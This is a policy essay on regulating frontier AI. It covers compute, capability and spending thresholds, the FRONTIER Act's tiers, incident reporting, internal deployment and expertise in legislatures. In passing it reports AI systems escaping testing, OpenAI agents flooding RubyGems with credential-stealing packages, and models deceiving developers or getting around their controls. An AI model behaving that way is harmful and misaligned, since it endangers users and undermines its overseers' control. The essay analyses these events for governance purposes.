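A competent administrator could run most of this scheme. But Hadfield says a model might be suspended, for example, because another developer has disclosed a dangerous capability that nobody else has tested for. Someone at the registry has to recognise that the disclosure is alarming, which takes at least interactional expertise. Registration therefore lets a government begin before it has many experts, and gives the experts it later hires information to work with.

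The scheme also has gaps that expertise would not fill. Registration begins when a developer wants to deploy a model, so it might not have covered the models that escaped from testing in the summer of 2026. Suspension works well for a model that customers use over the internet, but it cannot delete copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Reuel and colleagues add that badly designed registration or disclosure rules could burden researchers and favour large companies that can afford the paperwork.

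New York City has tried a disclosure law on a simpler kind of AI. Employers that use automated tools to hire or promote people must commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department responsible for enforcement reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while state auditors later reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

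The case shows that disclosure achieves little if the officials who receive it cannot judge it or do not ask colleagues who can. It does not show that every regulator needs engineers, because the state auditors did not need to know how to build a hiring tool to find these problems. Some of the failure was unrelated to expertise. When the auditors called the city's hotline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

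Under liability rules, officials need less technical expertise before harm occurs because they do not have to specify precautions. A developer that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to find effective precautions itself. Courts still have to answer technical questions afterward. Under a negligence rule, a judge has to decide whether the developer could have foreseen the harm and whether it followed good practice. Reuel and colleagues made this point about a liability directive that the EU was considering in 2024. Under *strict liability*, a company pays even if it was careful, so the victim does not have to prove fault but still has to show that the AI system caused the harm. The victim also has to know whom to sue, which is why Hadfield would register AI agents as well and link each one to a responsible person or company.

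Insurance moves some of the technical work to private firms, because an insurer that will have to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect a developer's safety practices and charge careless companies more. But insurers usually set prices from past losses, and there are none for a catastrophe that has never happened. A policy with a limit of a few billion dollars also wouldn't cover the losses from a pandemic. Liability and insurance are therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to the extreme ones that frontier rules mainly address. They can replace some rule-writing and some penalties, but they make incident investigation more important, because every claim depends on what caused the harm.

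### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

None of these measures determines how much risk the public should bear. Engineers can estimate a risk, but they have no special authority to say that other people must accept it.

Older industries set numerical limits, which separate the decision about how much risk to accept from the technical work of checking compliance. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator regards a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Engineers can work out whether a reactor meets these limits, but the regulator could not have chosen them by calculation.

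Frontier AI mostly lacks such limits. Developers instead use *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. These are based on what a model can do, not on how likely it is to cause harm or how much. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that technologists are setting society's tolerance for risk in place of democratic deliberation. Many specialists also don't want developers to set it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk. Those third parties might also be unelected experts, so the survey doesn't quite show support for a democratic decision.

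This argument is convincing for the first job on the list. It also bears on penalties and on who is covered, because both involve weighing one group's interests against another's, but it has little to do with the other jobs. It is also hard to put into practice, because nobody can calculate the yearly chance that a given model will contribute to a pandemic the way engineers calculate the chance of a reactor accident. If a legislature set a limit of one in a million, someone would have to translate it into a score on a test. Developers' engineers would probably do this, so they would again be making the choice. Elected officials should therefore approve the translation as well as the number, after experts have explained what each option would allow.

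### What legislators need to know

Legislators have to make that choice and write the law around it, but few members of the US Congress follow AI closely. In March 2026, Representative Don Beyer, who went back to university to study machine learning, guessed that perhaps 25 of about 430 House members were paying serious attention to AI policy (MeriTalk, *Beyer Says Lawmakers Are Behind on AI Policy, Calls for Bipartisan Action*). Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026) found more than two dozen members of Congress and governors who had rarely or never used AI (*An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*).

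Some of those members deny that this matters. Senator Tim Kaine said he had read a lot about AI and did not need to use it to write laws about it. Representative Frank Pallone compared AI to heroin, which legislators regulate without using. The comparison works for the decision to regulate but less well for the details, because a legislator who bans a drug can rely on chemists and doctors outside the drug trade to define it, and Congress has fewer experts outside the AI industry to call on.

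Using a chatbot would not teach legislators much about the systems that worry them most. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reports that Senate staff are allowed to use three chat tools but no agents that carry out tasks on their own. Caution makes sense, since an agent with access to a senator's files could leak them. But a demonstration on a computer with no sensitive data would avoid most of that risk and give staff a better idea of what they are writing rules for.

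Companies and outside groups fill much of the gap in Congress's knowledge of AI. In April, a House subcommittee invited AI executives, academics and businesses that use AI to a roundtable (AP, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* says that company-sponsored briefings take the place of independent advice, and that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. According to Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026), the six largest technology companies together have one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress.

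Fellowships are another source of help. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, Horizon places specialists in Congress and federal agencies, and the Foundation for American Innovation trains conservative staff. Critics say too many of these programmes have links to the technology industry. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks they do good overall, but asks why Congress relies on private money for expertise it could hire itself.

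Congress once employed its own technical experts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and closed in 1995. The office produced about 750 reports under a board that gave both parties equal weight. It cost $22 million a year at the end, and one advocate of reviving it estimates that a modern version would cost nearly $100 million. A technology team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has taken over part of the work and grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Germany kept its equivalent office, which helped its parliament publish a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT appeared.

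Transformer describes a modest aim for legislators, which is to know which questions to ask, which answers to distrust and when a seemingly neutral claim is political. They can do this without becoming AI researchers. For example, a legislator told by a company that a rule is technically impossible to follow could ask whether a rival already does what it requires. That takes some preparation and an adviser who works for neither company.

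### Checking a claim about biological weapons

Suppose a developer tells an official that its new model does not materially help a novice build a biological weapon. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, offer a checklist of what a developer should report about tests of this kind, and many of the questions below come from it. A lawyer with no scientific training can ask:

- Which version of the model did the company test, and is it the one the company will release?
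- What does "materially" mean, and did the company settle this before it saw the results?
- What result would have led it to the opposite conclusion?
- Who ran the tests, who paid for them, and did anyone involved disagree with the conclusion?
- How long did staff have to study the results before release?

A biologist must ask whether the tests resemble the real task:

- Do they cover the steps where novices usually fail, including work done by hand?
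- Which steps did the tests leave out, and how much do those matter?
- Were the participants really novices?
- Does success in the test amount to real progress towards a weapon?

The remaining questions need someone who has tested models:

- Did the testers switch off the safeguards, which can hide what a model is able to do?
- Did they try hard enough, with good prompts and tools, to bring out its full ability?
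- How much did the results vary from one run to the next?
- If another AI model graded the answers, did anyone compare its grades with those of human experts?

A lawyer could ask all of these questions, but only a specialist can judge the answers. The specialist does not have to work for the official. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that when details are too dangerous to publish, the developer should give them to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and publish that body's statement.

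The developer may support its claim with a laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial made public by February 2026. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

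In the AI group, 4 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet group. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order, so an official could not conclude from these counts that AI does not help or that it gets in the way. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI either greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

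The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but too few people succeeded for a strong comparison. They later calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In cell culture, one of the three core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than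 the comparison registered in advance.

One of the study's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up. The forum was consulted on the design but had no authority over it. The advance registration and blind assessment also make it harder for a funder to sway the result.

A biologist would notice that the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and that half of them came from biological fields. The researchers also cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure, but did so before they knew which group had done better. A model tester would approve of turning the safety filters off, but would point out that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. More skilled users might have got more help from the AI, although the participants who used it most did no better at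 cell culture than the rest.

So the trial does not establish the developer's claim. It makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for novices working alone on these tasks. Whether a 1.4-fold increase is "material" depends on the limit the government has set. Under one of Hadfield's example limits, a model must not raise the risk of a non-state group developing a biological weapon above the risk from existing tools, so even a modest increase would count. The official also needs evidence about the model the developer is asking about, which it has only just built, because the newest model in the trial came out in August 2025.

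## Choosing how technical the legal categories should be

The law has to establish which developers it covers before an official can require one to say whether its model helps people make biological weapons. Legislators have four main options. They can cover models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, models that show a dangerous ability in tests, developers above a certain size, or activities that could cause a certain kind of harm.

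Ideally, a legal category would let developers know before release whether a rule applies to them, and let an official without technical training check. It would also match the actual risk, be hard to evade and still make sense after several years of progress. The ratings below are rough judgements, but no category does well on all of these tests.

| Test | Training compute | Measured capability | Size of developer | Type of harm |
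|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone know it before release? | Yes, roughly, even before training | Only after testing | Yes | Only as a forecast |
| Can a non-expert check it? | Yes, given honest records and agreed counting rules | No | Mostly, with an accountant | After the harm, often; before it, no |
| Does it follow risk? | Loosely | More closely | Loosely | Yes, because it names the thing to prevent |
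| How can a developer evade it? | By getting more ability from less training | By testing badly | By splitting the company | By disputing what it could foresee |
| Does it age well? | Poorly | Fairly well, if the tests keep up | Better than compute | Well |

### How a compute threshold works

A language model processes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore approximately:

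training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the AI Act presumes a general-purpose model above that threshold poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its provider. The figure is below the threshold of 10^26 in California's SB 53 and in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. To reach 10^26 by training on the same text, Meta would have needed a model with about 1.07 trillion parameters.

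Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, has estimated the figures for some models whose developers did not publish them:

| Model or legal line | Training operations |
|---|---|
| EU line | 1 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023), Epoch's estimate | about 2 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024), by the formula | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Line in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act | 1 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025), Epoch's estimate | about 5 × 10^26 |

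The EU's threshold covers GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, but California's higher one does not. Estimates of training compute can be wrong by a wide margin. If OpenAI had used less than half the compute Epoch estimated for GPT-4, that model would fall below the EU's threshold too.

The main advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it from its plans, before there is a model to test. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why this once suited regulators. *Pretraining*, the initial training on a huge body of text, needed large amounts of scarce chips and energy, so officials could see who was doing it. Researchers had also found "scaling laws" that roughly predicted how much a model would improve with more compute. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) is more critical, and argues that compute became the measure because it was easy to count and turn into policy, while evidence about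 what models do in real use got less attention. Both accounts can be true, because officials need a measure they can apply.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research finding shows that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, chose that figure as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

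A rough number may be good enough if it only picks out models for a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" but supports using it as a first filter, then using capability tests to determine when a developer needs more safeguards. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) responds similarly to the researcher Sara Hooker, who had argued that such thresholds would soon become obsolete. It accepts some of her points but says she misjudged what the thresholds can and should do.

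This defence works better for false alarms than for missed models. If the filter catches a harmless model, its developer has to fill in some forms, which is tolerable as long as the duties stay light, but nobody looks more closely at a dangerous model that the filter misses.

### What the count leaves out

A developer can make a model more capable without further training by letting it do more computation each time someone uses it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. For a model with 405 billion parameters, a 500-token answer takes about 4 × 10^14 operations, and one with 50,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning takes about 4 × 10^16, a hundred times as many. The longer answer may solve a problem that the shorter one gets wrong, even though the model's training compute is the same. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds none that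 bases a duty on the computation a model does in use.

OpenAI demonstrated the problem in September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, by releasing o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that o1-mini, a much smaller version, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but that the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Larger training runs still help, as Bengio and colleagues report, but training compute is now one of several ways to increase capability and the only one that the thresholds count.

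Newer models may need less training compute than older ones. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, a less capable model that OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Both models could still be above the legal threshold, but a compute threshold is a reliable filter only if more capable models use more compute.

*Distillation* weakens the rule further. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then uses its output to train a smaller "student" that gains much of the teacher's ability. If the student has 70 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold. If regulators also count the training of a teacher the size of Llama 3.1, the total is 4.4 × 10^25, well above that threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting teachers and warns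 that developers could game a rule that ignores discarded training runs. However, it would exclude openly available resources from the count, which might let a developer lower its total by choosing an open-weight teacher.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for some purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. A developer that starts from someone else's model can therefore produce a powerful model with very little compute of its own.

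A legislature can repair some of this by specifying what counts, but then the simple number becomes a technical document. Ball and Ramakrishnan list some of the questions it would have to settle:

- Does the count include computation used to generate artificial training data?
- If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does all its later use count as training?
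- If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, does the law also cover the smaller models that use it?

American states could each answer these questions differently, and the same model might then be covered in one state and exempt in another. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification. Its definition does not mention synthetic data, failed runs or teacher models.

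Even with a perfect rule for counting training compute, outsiders would have little data to apply it to for the closed models of 2026. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, examined the year's most prominent AI incident, the attack on Hugging Face, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and a companion piece on California. It found no public data that would show whether the model mainly responsible was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Five months after the attack, outsiders still cannot tell whether California's main category covers that model.

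### Using capability as the trigger

Regulating models for what they can do seems more sensible. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. A legal capability threshold would cover a small model that had become dangerous through distillation or long reasoning, and would exempt a huge model that turned out to be harmless.

Nobody knows a model's capabilities until someone has tested it, and good tests require expertise and can still give misleading results. During training, when some of the risks first appear, a model's abilities may still be changing. Specialists also disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, so a legislature that listed those properties today would be taking sides in an unresolved scientific debate.

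Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the more troubling objection that a capability trigger gives companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since the law covers them only if they find one. This would be especially harmful now, when the public relies on developers for most of what it knows about their models.

The objection is strong against using capability to decide who has to test, but much weaker if the law picks out developers by some other measure, requires all of them to test, and uses the results to decide which safeguards they need. A company that tests badly would then be breaking a duty, and it could not escape the law by finding nothing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends a similar division of labour.

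The June executive order, with its classified assessment of cyber abilities, comes closest to a capability trigger in American government. Its critics object more to the secrecy than to the choice of measure. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, claims that the administration regularly holds back frontier releases on "unspecified criteria". A government can make a capability category public, but publishing the tests makes them easier to train for and, in biology or cybersecurity, may also show attackers what to try.

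### Regulating the developer

Ball and the legal scholar Ramakrishnan would base the legal category on the company. Ball later worked in the White House science office and is now at OpenAI. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

Regulators approve each drug individually because a drug takes years to develop and does not become riskier once the manufacturer has shipped it. They supervise a bank as a whole because its products change constantly and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Frontier AI looks more like banking, because developers modify their models all the time and the danger often depends on how the company runs them.

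Some risks also don't come from any particular model. A foreign government might steal a training method that a company guarded carelessly, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A company could also run hundreds of small models together, none of which crosses a threshold alone. Rules that attach duties to each model miss all of these risks. Attaching the duties to the company lets regulators cover its security, its staff and all of its models together.

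Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach avoids having to define a "new model", which is hard when developers build new products by adjusting and combining old ones. At regular intervals, a company would report any major new capabilities it had found. It would also report between those dates before making a decision that could bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk. These requirements would apply whether or not the company called the result a new model.

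A generalist can check spending more easily than training compute, but still needs some technical help. The sample clause covers research aimed at models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". An accountant can add up invoices but can't tell which projects have that aim, so someone with interactional expertise has to sort the spending first. Most frontier developers spend so much more than $1 billion that the sorting will rarely change whether they meet the threshold.

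A company might try to split its research between subsidiaries to keep each one below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat linked companies as one, for example in banking and labour law. They also expect a sudden reorganisation to be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

If developers well behind the frontier can one day cheaply build systems that help people make biological weapons, a spending test will miss them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this. They argue that the largest companies would still need their own rules, because new kinds of risk would tend to appear there first, and that society would have to invest heavily in protecting its infrastructure. This is reasonable, but a spending test would still cover only the organisations most likely to create a new danger,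 and not the developers who could later reproduce it for less money.

### The tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, combines compute with company size. Each tier adds to the duties of the one before:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
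| Large | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register |
| Very large | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Hire a licensed private body to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

The financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies, so a company can't avoid them just by splitting its business among affiliates. These figures are from July and could change. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the sponsors were rewriting the bill so that it would not override stronger state laws, and that they had not released the new text.

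Combining the tests stops the law from reaching too far. Many banks and carmakers spend heavily on AI, but few train models with 10^26 operations. A university that trained such a model would face only the lightest duties.

Because a developer has to meet every condition, a gap in any one of them becomes a gap in the law. A company that spends $10 billion and builds a dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the bill. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing stays in the lowest tier because it lacks the $50 million in revenue. The definition of spending also includes money spent on security and evaluation, so a company close to a spending threshold would move nearer to it by testing its models more thoroughly, though for most developers this will be a small part of the total.

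Ball and Ramakrishnan mention joining the tests with "or" instead. The law would then apply to any developer that met either test, so it would cover more harmless companies and miss fewer dangerous ones than it would with "and". Which is better depends on how burdensome the duties are. It makes sense to use "or" for a duty that costs little, such as registering or reporting an incident, and "and" for one that costs a lot, such as a continuing outside assessment.

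The bill also lets the responsible official in the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. One argument for this is that as chips get cheaper, more companies will cross 10^26 with models that are no longer near the frontier, and a regulator with few experts should not spend its time on them. The limit also reassures smaller companies that an ambitious official cannot extend the law to them.

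But it fits badly with the purpose the bill gives the official. The thresholds are supposed to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, allowing for advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances can make a smaller model as dangerous as today's largest. If that happened at 5 × 10^25 operations, that purpose would call for a lower threshold, but the official would have to ask Congress for one.

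### Defining the harm

The most natural way to describe what a safety law should prevent is to name the harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, a *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving help that is not publicly available in making a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

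Anyone can understand 50 deaths, and officials can count them after a disaster, but the law has to work before the disaster, when the number is a forecast. In the laboratory trial, AI made success on a typical task perhaps 1.4 times as likely. To work out the catastrophic risk from that result, someone would have to estimate how many people might try to make a weapon, how many would succeed without AI, whether help in a laboratory translates into help with an attack, and how many people the attack would hurt. Biologists and security specialists would give very different answers. Whoever made the estimate would also have to decide whether the same help was available elsewhere, since the definition excludes information available from other public sources.

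The bill then requires a second forecast, because it treats mitigation as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. The assessor has to compare, for example, a small chance of a pandemic with the value of faster medical research. The earlier objection that engineers have no special authority to set society's tolerance for risk applies fully here, because the test sounds like cost accounting but leaves that decision to whoever does the assessment.

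The numbers also exclude harms that most people would call catastrophic. If a model contributed to ten separate incidents that killed 40 people each, none would meet the threshold, although 400 people would have died. A market crash would not count as property damage either, because the bill excludes losses in share value.

Definitions based on harm cause a different problem when a law uses them to decide which incidents a company must report. California's SB 53 has four categories of "critical safety incident", and LawAI points out that three of them require physical harm to have already happened. If a foreign state stole a frontier model's parameters, the developer would have to report the theft only if it caused death or injury. The fourth category covers models that deceive their developers, but only when the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which a developer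 cannot judge with any confidence.

LawAI recommends that California list observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, and require a report whether or not anyone gets hurt. This is an improvement for a state with few experts, because an engineer at the company knows whether a model got out of its test environment, and an official can understand the report without predicting what might have followed. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach. It makes any loss of control reportable but keeps California's wording on deception.

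A list of events can also go out of date, because models may do things nobody thought to include. LawAI would therefore let the state's emergency office add categories, and would have companies report near misses they consider important.

### Models that never leave the company

Most of these laws grew out of product regulation, which was written for companies that develop a product, test it and then sell it. But frontier developers increasingly use their best models themselves, to write code and do research, before or instead of selling them. These models deserve attention because, as Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, companies often run them with fewer safeguards, sometimes in versions that comply with any request, and may let them change internal code or start training runs. There are also no outside users or journalists to notice when something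 goes wrong.

Kwon and Casper examined four laws and bills from 2025 and found gaps in all of them. The clearest gap was in a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would ban companies from deploying a model that had not complied with it. The bill defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access, so the ban could never apply to a model kept inside the company.

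California and New York cover internal use better. They also tie public reports to outside release, but they require the largest developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use, and to send the state a confidential summary every quarter. These developers must review their risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff who use the model, the hours it runs or how far the company relies on its work, so the company will probably choose the reading that suits it.

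In Europe, whether the law covers an unreleased model depends on the difference between a model and a system. The AI Act mainly covers general-purpose models that a company has placed on the EU market. Kwon and Casper think it can still cover many internal models, because a company that builds a model into a working system for its own use may be treated as having put the model on the market. LawAI considers this less certain. It reports that OpenAI did not intend to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, but that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale during the incident. Sol's involvement strengthened the case for applying the Act to the whole incident. If the next incident involves only unreleased models, a developer could argue that it has nothing to report.

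The regulator's lack of information makes this worse. It usually has to show that the law covers the company or the model before it can demand records, but the evidence for that is in the records. Registration helps, and New York requires large developers to register, but a register of companies does not show which models they are running.

Internal models also have no release date to mark when they change. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February. By March the system might be considerably more capable, but if the company considers each adjustment minor, it never has to report a new assessment outside the quarterly summary.

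The FRONTIER Act also defines deployment as giving third parties access, but some of its duties go beyond deployment. A large developer must register before developing or operating a frontier model and must regularly summarise the risks of internal use. The outside assessment of very large developers also covers internal models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's internal use in an emergency. Developers in the lowest tier have fewer such duties. One that uses its model only internally must report critical incidents but never has to publish the report that accompanies a release.

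LawAI proposes that California require frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their foundation models, including those still in training. It would then no longer matter whether a particular model was above the 10^26 threshold or on the market. The threshold would still determine which companies must report, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above it. Regulators would also have to avoid overloading ordinary research with paperwork, since models in training often behave in unintended but harmless ways. Limiting the duty to a short list of serious events would keep the burden small.

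### Precise rules and broad standards

Legal theorists distinguish *rules*, such as a speed limit, from *standards*, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. A compute threshold is a rule, and a duty to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level is a standard. Most of the expert work on a rule happens when legislators write or revise it, while a standard requires experts each time someone applies it.

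Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for precise legal categories using the example of an imaginary developer called Unicorn. Unicorn spent well over $100 million on training in the previous year, and its next training run will use four times the legal threshold. Its engineers and lawyers can work out from these two numbers that the law now applies, without anyone telling them. The group calls such a test "self-executing" and compares it to the thresholds in tax law.

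*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that imperfect measures are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies. They also limit favouritism. If officials can hold back a release without publishing their criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the company was dangerous or just unpopular. A company that has clearly crossed a published line has little room to contest a fine, while one accused of taking "unacceptable" risks can hire experts to dispute the charge for years.

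The argument against precision is that a clear rule can still miss its purpose. In *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, LawAI calls this the *governance misspecification problem*, which arises when a legal rule relies on a substitute for what legislators care about and the substitute fails. For example, a threshold of 10^26 operations would clearly exclude a model trained with 9 × 10^25, even if that model had a dangerous capability.

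Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. The Act leaves these to *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to check whether a very large developer's safety framework is adequate. This way, Congress would not have to amend the law each time testing methods improved.

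Someone still has to decide what "adequate" means. Under the bill, each IVO proposes its own measures and methods when it applies for a licence, and the Commerce Department has to find them sufficient. Broad wording therefore moves the need for expertise from the legislature to the regulator and the IVOs. An official who cannot judge a proposal will tend to approve it, so if the regulator has few experts, private bodies will in practice write the rules.

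Europe's experience with the phrase "serious incident" shows that guidelines can clarify a legal category quickly but may still leave companies uncertain about what it covers. The AI Act's definition includes death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property, but lawyers tend to read "property" as physical objects, which would leave out most hacking. The Commission issued guidelines saying that the definition also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which LawAI thinks is the right reading given the law's purpose. Issuing them took far less time than amending the law would have, but they don't bind courts or companies. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that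 legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

The two approaches suit different parts of a law. Precise rules are most useful for deciding who is covered and which events they must report, because many companies have to answer these questions quickly, often without the regulator's help. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's study of California's law, counts which companies to cover among the choices that will shape the state's regime for years, so it is worth making the answer public and easy to check. A broad standard is more useful for deciding whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, because the right safeguards change with each generation of models and only a handful of companies need an individual judgement.

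A precise threshold still needs a way to cover models that fall below it but pose a systemic risk. The AI Act allows the Commission to designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities justify it. This reintroduces discretion and requires people who can assess capabilities, but only for the exceptions. If the Commission has to publish its reasons for each designation, developers and courts can examine them, which they cannot do with a classified list.

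## Keeping the rules current as models change

A legal threshold or a list of reportable events reflects the models its drafters knew about. The EU can designate individual models that fall below its compute threshold, but if it has to do this often, the threshold needs changing. How soon it needs changing depends on how much models improve while a law is being written and put into effect.

### How much models improve during a legal delay

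The time horizon gives a rough measure of how fast models are changing. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the length of task a leading model completes 50% of the time doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), by UK AISI, gives 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months.

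If a legal step takes t months and the horizon doubles every d months, then during that step the horizon grows by a factor of:

growth = 2^(t/d)

| Legal delay | Length | Growth at 7 months per doubling | Growth at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rulemaking under the FRONTIER Act | 180 days | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Illinois's SB 315 to its first audits | 18 months | 6 times | 23 times |
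| EU AI Act, from proposal (April 2021) to enforcement powers (August 2026) | 63 months | about 500 times | Not meaningful, because this rate describes only recent years |

If the best model could complete one-hour tasks when Illinois's 18 months began, the best model at the time of the first audits would complete six-hour tasks at the slower rate, or tasks of almost three working days at the faster one. An auditor who had prepared for a model that could complete one-hour tasks would then have to examine a company running the more capable model.

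The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's January data gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, which would raise the Illinois figure to about 70 times. METR has since lowered its values for recent models, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The difference between 23 and 70 is too uncertain to base a staffing budget on, but even the slowest rate gives a large change over 18 months.

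A longer horizon also doesn't mean a model is proportionately more dangerous. METR's tasks come mostly from software work, so they are weak evidence of whether a model can help someone grow a virus. Some legal duties go out of date faster than others. A list of required tests may be useless within a year, but a duty to report the theft of a model's parameters makes as much sense for a model with a three-day horizon as for one with a one-hour horizon.

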